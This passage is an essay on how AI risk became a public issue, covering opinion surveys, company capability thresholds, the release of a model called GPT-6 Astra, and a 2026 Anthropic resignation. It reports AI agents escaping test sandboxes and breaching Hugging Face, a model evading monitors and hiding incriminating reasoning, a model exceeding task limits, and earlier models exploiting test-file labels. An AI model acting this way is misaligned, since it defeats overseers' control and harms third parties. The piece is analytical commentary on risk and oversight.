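O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, to compare researchers' answers with the public's. Nine per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could do nothing good for people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

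The researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public respondents from one, so small differences between the groups mean little.

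In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. Both groups wanted more regulation, but the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects. Fifty-six per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, where 73 per cent of experts and 23 per cent of the public expected a positive effect.

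Luye Bao and others sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology, in a study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. The public was more often sceptical or hard to classify.

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for how likely, risky, useful and desirable they were. The public sample had 1,100 people and roughly matched the German population. The expert sample had 119 academics, recruited through the researchers' contacts and lists of authors, and 77 of them were based in Germany.

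The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or negative) to +100 (will happen, or positive).

| In ten years, AI… | Likely? Experts | Likely? Public | Good or bad? Experts | Good or bad? Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | −48 | −44 |
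| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | −4 | −22 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| is humorous | +44 | −18 | +32 | +10 |

The public and the experts disagreed most about how likely AI was to be funny. Among the harms, they disagreed most about whether AI would destroy humanity, which the public thought more likely than the experts did. The public also thought loneliness and loss of control more likely. The experts thought it much more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, rating this +67 against the public's +13.

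Part of the gap over extinction may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but their own figures show the opposite, with −43 for the public and −81 for the experts. Ordinary Germans surely mind extinction at least as much as academics do, so many of them probably kept to the middle of the scale, as their scores on most other statements suggest. People who answer this way will also seem to find an extreme event fairly likely. This can't explain the answers about losing control, because the public average was on the "will happen" side and the expert average was not. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages are rough.

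The row on jobs best shows how each group defines the problem. Both the public and the experts expected AI to destroy many jobs, and the experts were slightly surer of it. The public thought this was bad, while the experts were close to neutral on average. Spector and Kitsuse's definition depends on this distinction between a condition and whether people consider it a problem.

The public was also less likely than the experts to think AI would improve health or help with everyday tasks, but more likely to think it would outsmart people or become conscious. The German public's fears seem closer to the plot of a film than to the fear on LessWrong, which comes from confidence in AI's future abilities. However, the survey did not ask where people got their fears.

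### Concerns with their own campaigners

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent said the same of AI escaping human control. Of those who had used a chatbot, 85 per cent found it at least somewhat helpful.

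More than half of Americans seemed to expect extinction when polled, yet warnings of extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues made Americans choose between messages in the same month. People will agree that extinction is likely when a pollster suggests it, but choose messages about jobs or children when they have to pick one. "Somewhat likely" also covers a wide range of probabilities, and the answer has no consequences for the person giving it.

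People's actions, when no pollster or AI-risk organisation has prompted them, are a better guide than survey answers to what they think the problem is. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on both AI companies and their opponents, described the American opposition in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, posted on the effective altruists' forum. Labour unions worry about jobs. Social conservatives are alarmed by AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Environmentalists fight data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, and advocates of states' rights oppose federal attempts to override state laws on AI. Opponents have mostly protested and voted against data centres, though there have been a few violent attacks. This is one reporter's account and not a count, but each of these groups existed before AI and brought its own cause to the issue.

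Concern about AI's effect on jobs has the broadest support but the weakest organisation. Sun compares today's office workers with twentieth-century factory workers, whose unions bargained over new machines and tied wages to the extra output. Most office workers have no union, and she thinks this is why they express their anger in other ways, such as booing at graduation ceremonies. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, from King's College London, reports that 53 per cent of the British public support government-guaranteed retraining, and the same share support a tax on companies to pay for it. Two-thirds want close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development.

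Concern about children and chatbots has the support of parents' groups and religious conservatives, and since the death of Adam Raine it has also had a case that newspapers can easily report. Data centres are easier to campaign on than alignment because they are built in particular places, where residents can attend planning meetings about them.

No obvious group is campaigning about the loss of human contact. Germans thought loneliness was much more likely than the experts did, and the British public's complaint about customer service may partly be about having to talk to a machine. The campaign against AI companions comes closest, but it covers only part of the worry. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect such a concern to stay marginal, however many people share it, until somebody makes it their job to promote it.

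### The same problem or several?

These worries about AI can arguably be treated as one problem. Sun thinks distrust of concentrated corporate power drives the backlash more than any feature of the technology. She describes people who hear executives admit to grave risks, see them carry on anyway, and have no way to stop them. The pause letter similarly objected to unelected technology leaders making such decisions. The 2026 declaration that the Future of Life Institute signed with unions, parents' groups and Christian organisations also treats these worries as parts of one cause.

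One argument against treating AI's risks as a single problem is that solving one would leave others in place. If researchers worked out how to make AI do exactly what its owners want, the risk of losing control would largely disappear, but employers could replace staff more easily, and data centres would still need water and electricity. If unions won a guarantee that nobody would lose a job to AI, a dangerous system could still escape from a laboratory. The problems also have different victims and remedies, and for unions the danger is that AI will work well enough to replace workers.

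The problems are better described as separate ones whose campaigners face the same companies. The campaigners can cooperate for a time, since a halt to new data centres would please environmentalists and slow the training of larger models. They would stop cooperating once somebody offered one group what it wanted, such as a data centre that runs on clean power.

Local opposition to data centres over energy and the environment also shows that public concern need not come from experts. Only 1.4 per cent of the UCL answers were about energy and resources and 1.3 per cent about the environment, which almost nobody working in a company mentioned. AI researchers may not notice that public concern has other sources, since the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that they tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, in which people object to a technology because they don't understand it.

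### Does worry follow coverage?

If publicity made AI risk a social problem, public worry should rise after news coverage and fall when the coverage stops. Testing this would require asking the public the same question many times, and the YouGov figure comes from a single survey.

Pew has asked Americans a vaguer question over a longer period, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It had risen to 52 per cent by August 2023, after the two open letters and months of headlines, and was still 50 per cent in 2025.

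The publicity account predicts this rise, but Americans were also trying chatbots during those months, and no poll can separate the effect of using a product from the effect of reading about it. The account fits the years after 2023 less well. Google searches for "AI extinction" had dropped to almost nothing, and MIRI's staff were getting fewer calls from journalists, yet concern hardly fell. A defender of the account could answer that only talk of extinction had died down, while news about AI in general kept coming. That is a fair reply, and Pew's question is too broad to settle the matter, because someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about a job, a child or a data centre.

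In repeated surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction rose from 5 to 10 per cent between October 2023 and December 2024. Headlines about extinction were fading at the time, so this is the opposite of what the publicity account predicts. The mean rose by only about two points, however. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of them change their minds. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Expecting powerful machines sooner gives researchers a reason to worry more, regardless of press coverage.

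The surveys of researchers also attract media coverage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the first one was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Researchers' guesses become headlines about what experts believe, and some of the people who read those headlines will answer the next survey.

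## How OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra dangerous and released it

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level on its scale for hacking. It began releasing the model two days later. The companies that build the largest models usually judge risk by what a particular model can do, rather than by asking researchers how likely a catastrophe is, as AI Impacts does. They set a level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, test each new model against it, and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches it.

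OpenAI had no such scale in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs. It published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. This was probably the first time an AI company's warning about its own product led to that accusation. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It had never said what would count as too dangerous, so nobody could check either decision against a rule.

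### What "Critical" means

OpenAI published the first version of its rules in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks three areas of danger that meet its five conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or beyond repair.

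| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does the practical work without people |
| Hacking | Removes the limits on how many attacks people can carry out | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
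| AI that improves AI | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research completely |

A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented kind of danger and needs those safeguards earlier, while the company is still developing it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so the leaders can decide without it. A committee of the board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may give evidence, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

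### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and announced this the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

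Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists none for that level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model got there. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the stricter rules, which complies with the framework if those rules count as the missing safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 wording and mentioned no new version. It was therefore still working out what the highest level required when it already had a model that might have reached it.

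OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. These delays are weaker evidence that the threshold works than they seem, because the two-week pause came after other OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra dangerous in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company's specialists had watched the model break into a well-protected browser and operating system without their guidance. It had also scored 100 per cent on a public test of hacking skill, though OpenAI thinks its training data may have included some of the answers.

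The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found more limited abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involved real software and hardware. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven problems in the top category.

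The two findings may be compatible, since the testers chose different targets and probably gave the model different amounts of time and computing power. But they show how much judgement the designation involved. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and under the framework, the advisory group is meant to weigh all the evidence instead of applying a pass mark. Someone reading the threshold more strictly might have left Astra at High. A cautious company would have chosen the more alarming label, as OpenAI did, but a company that wanted attention might have chosen it too.

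The pass marks that do exist also rest on judgement. OpenAI set preliminary pass marks for three new biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short of all three. OpenAI retired two older tests at the same time. In one, some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test files that each question had a single right answer.

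### The safeguards

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with its most advanced hacking functions restricted to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later, through an access programme called Daybreak Blue, to people doing defensive work. Everyone else got a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also has other programs that monitor for misuse and can block what the model fails to refuse.

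The company also watches for harmful actions that nobody asked for. Its monitors check Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and can stop a task. The August post estimates that monitoring of this kind adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company is unlikely to spend that much on a safeguard that exists only for show.

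However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the company still released its most capable model for hacking even though monitoring, one of its main checks, works less well on it.

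OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The medical device company's engineers could measure an error rate and compare it with an agreed limit, but nobody can do that for an attack that has not happened.

A capability threshold also measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the highest capability threshold, but later in September it shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the successor had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks.

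### Anthropic's different lines

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes the areas tested under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misbehaviour by the model itself. Hacking is not among them. In a September card for two other models, Anthropic described their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released, but reported them under a separate heading. Anthropic's policy therefore does not seem to have a threshold for hacking, the ability that put Astra at OpenAI's highest level.

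Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats one threshold for chemical and biological weapons as reached, but not another, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. A headline has room for only one of these findings, but whether the model is "dangerous" in the company's own terms depends on which threshold the reader has in mind.

The wording of a threshold can also change as models get closer to it. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, compares two versions of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The earlier version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The later version requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may always have meant that. But the new wording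 sounds harder to satisfy, and outsiders can't check what a company meant by a threshold it both writes and interprets.

Anthropic had made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may overtake it. One objection is that companies this close together rarely have such a lead, so all of them could avoid ever pausing.

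OpenAI has a similar but narrower clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must announce the change, show that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI publicly called on the leading developers to adopt common thresholds, with proof of safeguards before anyone crosses the next one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it") reports that one purpose was to keep careful companies from losing business.

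### How a capability became a risk

OpenAI has given technical meanings to the ordinary English words "Critical" and "High". A forum member who says "instrumental convergence" to a reporter has to explain the term, but a company that says "critical" does not seem to need to, so reporters can easily repeat the word and get its meaning wrong.

In the framework, a capability is what a model can do, and the remaining risk depends on the safeguards around it. OpenAI could therefore announce on the same day that Astra's hacking ability was Critical and that the risk was low enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk" under the framework. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg notice from the previous December, had likewise put "'High' risk" in its headline. Fortune (2026) kept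 the distinction and wrote of a "critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI's wording makes the release sound like the last step of a procedure, but a reader who knows only that the risk is critical will find it baffling or reckless.

Other headlines were more dramatic than the documents but not wrong. On 7 August OpenAI wrote only of pausing some internal activities, but the headline of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was about a delayed release, which OpenAI confirmed in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described stricter security controls as a lockdown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used the plainer "rewrite" for OpenAI's promise that its framework would "evolve".

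The framework allows OpenAI to release a model with any ability, however dangerous, if the company's leaders think the safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* nonetheless described the framework as the document OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is "too dangerous to ship", a phrase that recalls the coverage of GPT-2.

### Who reads a system card?

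OpenAI describes the account of the safeguards in Astra's card as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. The advisory group and the company's leaders used that report to decide on the release. In Best's terms, the report is an insider claim, and OpenAI used the card to tell everyone else about a decision its leaders had already made.

Regulators are one audience, although OpenAI also writes separately for them. In May 2026 it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI 2026). The document warns that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the framework that governs releases. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, its definition covers single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion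 in property damage. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore count in the document for regulators but fall well short of "severe harm" in the framework that governs releases.

Legislators can get the news through the press. The website of Ted Lieu, an American congressman, carries a press story that explains "Critical" as the ability to attack sophisticated defences without instructions. Customers want to know whether the product will work, so the designation post warns them that the new safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Customers may also want the restricted abilities. In November OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an announcement of a model called GPT-6 Cyber under the label "Product".

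Researchers and specialist commentators read the technical detail. *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter post by thezvi, is entirely about Anthropic's July card. The Astra card has a log of corrections, though few reporters would notice if it were missing. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

OpenAI gave reporters shorter versions of its disclosures. It gave the August news to Axios first, and its launch summary reduces the card to seven points, beginning with the Critical threshold. Reporters did more than repeat the company's message. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, used OpenAI's own disclosures to explain why the model was "so controversial", and paid particular attention to how hard it was to monitor.

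Anthropic's system cards give reporters less to write about. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) states that the model is not more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Readers need to know about Fable 5 and what "alignment risk" means to understand this. The card is public, but like a LessWrong post, it is written mainly for people who have followed the subject for some time. The Astra announcements addressed both those people and the general public, using a word that the two groups would understand differently.

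### What the thresholds leave out

The five conditions exclude most of what worries the public. OpenAI originally withheld GPT-2 out of concern that people would mass-produce deceptive text, a risk the framework no longer covers. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline saying that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as "a critical risk". Disinformation was among the three harms that both AI researchers and the British public chose most often in the UCL comparison.

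Job losses are missing too. They could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they do not meet the condition that harm be immediate or beyond repair, because they would probably build up over years and governments can retrain or compensate people. They would also result from intended use, so a safeguard against misuse would not help a translator whose employer uses the model as OpenAI recommends.

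The framework has no threshold for concentration of power. Its highest level for AI research covers the risk that progress might outrun the company's ability to keep control, but not how much power the company would have if it did keep control. Restricting Astra's hacking functions may even concentrate power further. It keeps the functions from criminals, but it also lets a private company choose who may use a tool that it considers capable of breaking into many of the world's best-protected systems.

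Harms to one person at a time, such as the suicide of Adam Raine, fall below OpenAI's threshold unless they add up to thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI does test how the model responds to users who may harm themselves, and the Astra card reports separate results for those under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor on all six tests for minors. But the framework sets no High or Critical level for these results and does not require OpenAI to halt development if a future model does worse.

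## An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, five days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Members of LessWrong had been saying similar things to each other since 2009, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. But Coxon's post made headlines, and within two days politicians in the United States and Britain were calling for pauses, bans and a treaty.

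### Two incidents and a letter

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about the break-in at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

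About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also got out of a test environment and into real computer systems. PBS reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Some later coverage misdescribed the July attack. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* called it a joint project of OpenAI and Hugging Face, although Hugging Face was the victim.

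The same month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a milder request than the six-month halt in the 2023 pause letter. Senior staff can raise concerns in their own company's meetings, so they have little need for an open letter unless they think no company can slow down alone.

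### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

Coxon had trained as a mathematician at Cambridge and spent three years on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes most of his thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

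Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This contradicts the claim that executives exaggerate the danger for publicity. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but his colleagues could, and several supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

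Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is too broad, however. His own thread excludes many people at OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told WIRED that expressions such as "crunch time" were quotations from colleagues at Anthropic. Only about 3 per cent of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry. Hubinger's figure is similar to the 10 per cent median in AI Impacts' survey, but his claim is much more alarming because the survey question had no ten-year deadline and was not only about extinction.

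The two men's claims were easy to confuse. Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability and a later date. Richard Seymour wrote in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that Coxon claimed "a high chance" that a superintelligence would escape and lead to extinction. In the thread, Coxon wrote only that this "could" happen.

### From a thread to the evening news

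The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Fortune (2026) put the figure above 150 million on 10 September. Earlier resignation posts had drawn far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Someone who sees a post twice can count as two views, so claims that Coxon's post reached 100 million people are probably too high, but the gap between it and the others is too large for repeat views to affect the comparison much.

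The Wall Street Journal, TIME, NBC News and Variety covered the story, and Coxon appeared on CNN and Fox News. This list comes mostly from The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that objected to the attention because Coxon was neither senior nor, in its view, technically distinguished, and had only recently joined Anthropic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of harm from AI, which logged the resignation as an "incident or hazard" (OECD, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026). Anyone who uses the number of entries to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous will therefore count Coxon's warning as evidence that it is.

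On 9 September, the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate. Hinton said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that 1 per cent would be a very foolish assumption, and that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, repeated the figure, and when he confirmed it she said, "Wow... oh my God." NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* includes his doubts in the text but not in the headline. Viewers who saw only the short clip that Newsnight posted would have heard a Nobel laureate confirm the figure without hearing him say that it was a guess.

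Hinton also helped bring instrumental convergence, one of LessWrong's basic arguments, to a mass audience. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol.

### Amodei's essay and the politicians

Anthropic's chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his prediction that within six to twelve months badly aligned agents could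 set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

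Politicians had begun to react before Coxon's essay appeared. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. By May, Sanders had already held a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss the panel in a podcast episode from that month, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

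President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress could do little before the midterm elections. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and the Associated Press reported that he and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

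By late November the debate had moved on to what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. He also rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. This is in tension with Hubinger's estimate, though a person can estimate a risk and still think it can be reduced. On 2 December the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. He thought Amodei had to believe this, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to set an example.

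### What the polls found

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after the post. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that Public First carried out for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Of 2,064 adults, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to choose "almost certainly". At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

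These figures may not be the effect of a frightening month. In October 2025, 53 per cent had already told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, though the questions are too different to measure any change between the polls. When pollsters repeated a question, the answers hardly changed. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 1,277. Quinnipiac reported that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Yet 69 per cent of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

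Support for a halt depended on the other options people were given. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

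After three weeks of headlines about machines killing everyone, 52 per cent of people told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. The researchers in the UCL survey had also put misuse first.

### Why did an old claim have a new effect?

Coxon's experience building the technology is often given as the reason people listened to him, but it does not fully explain the response. Hinton and Ilya Sutskever had better credentials, and their departures caused less of a stir. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over safety.

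Some people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, which may have mattered more. Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former employees had made such claims before, and that he found the replies more shocking, starting with Hubinger's. It is easier for a company to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled than to dismiss the head of its own alignment science team that way.

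The July incidents provided concrete examples for Coxon's warning. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, in a passage quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, and thought it had made agreements between American companies more likely. However, most of the people in Engagious's August sessions had never heard of the attack. It probably did more to prepare reporters, legislators and engineers, who had followed it, for the warning than it did to prepare the people who shared Coxon's post.

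Lichtenberg gives the most weight to public anger about data centres, which were barely an issue when Hinton resigned. By September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about their electricity bills. In the first three months of the year, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it. People worried about their electricity bills may be more willing to believe an insider who accuses AI companies of recklessness, even if they do not fear extinction. Three-quarters of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

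This resembles Ungar's account of 1988, when a claim scientists had been making for years drew wide attention during a drought. Sharma's resignation from the same company in February 2026 complicates the comparison. It got about a million views, just as polls were starting to show a majority against data centres. Unease had grown by September, but so had the number of incidents, and with a single case nobody can say how much each contributed.

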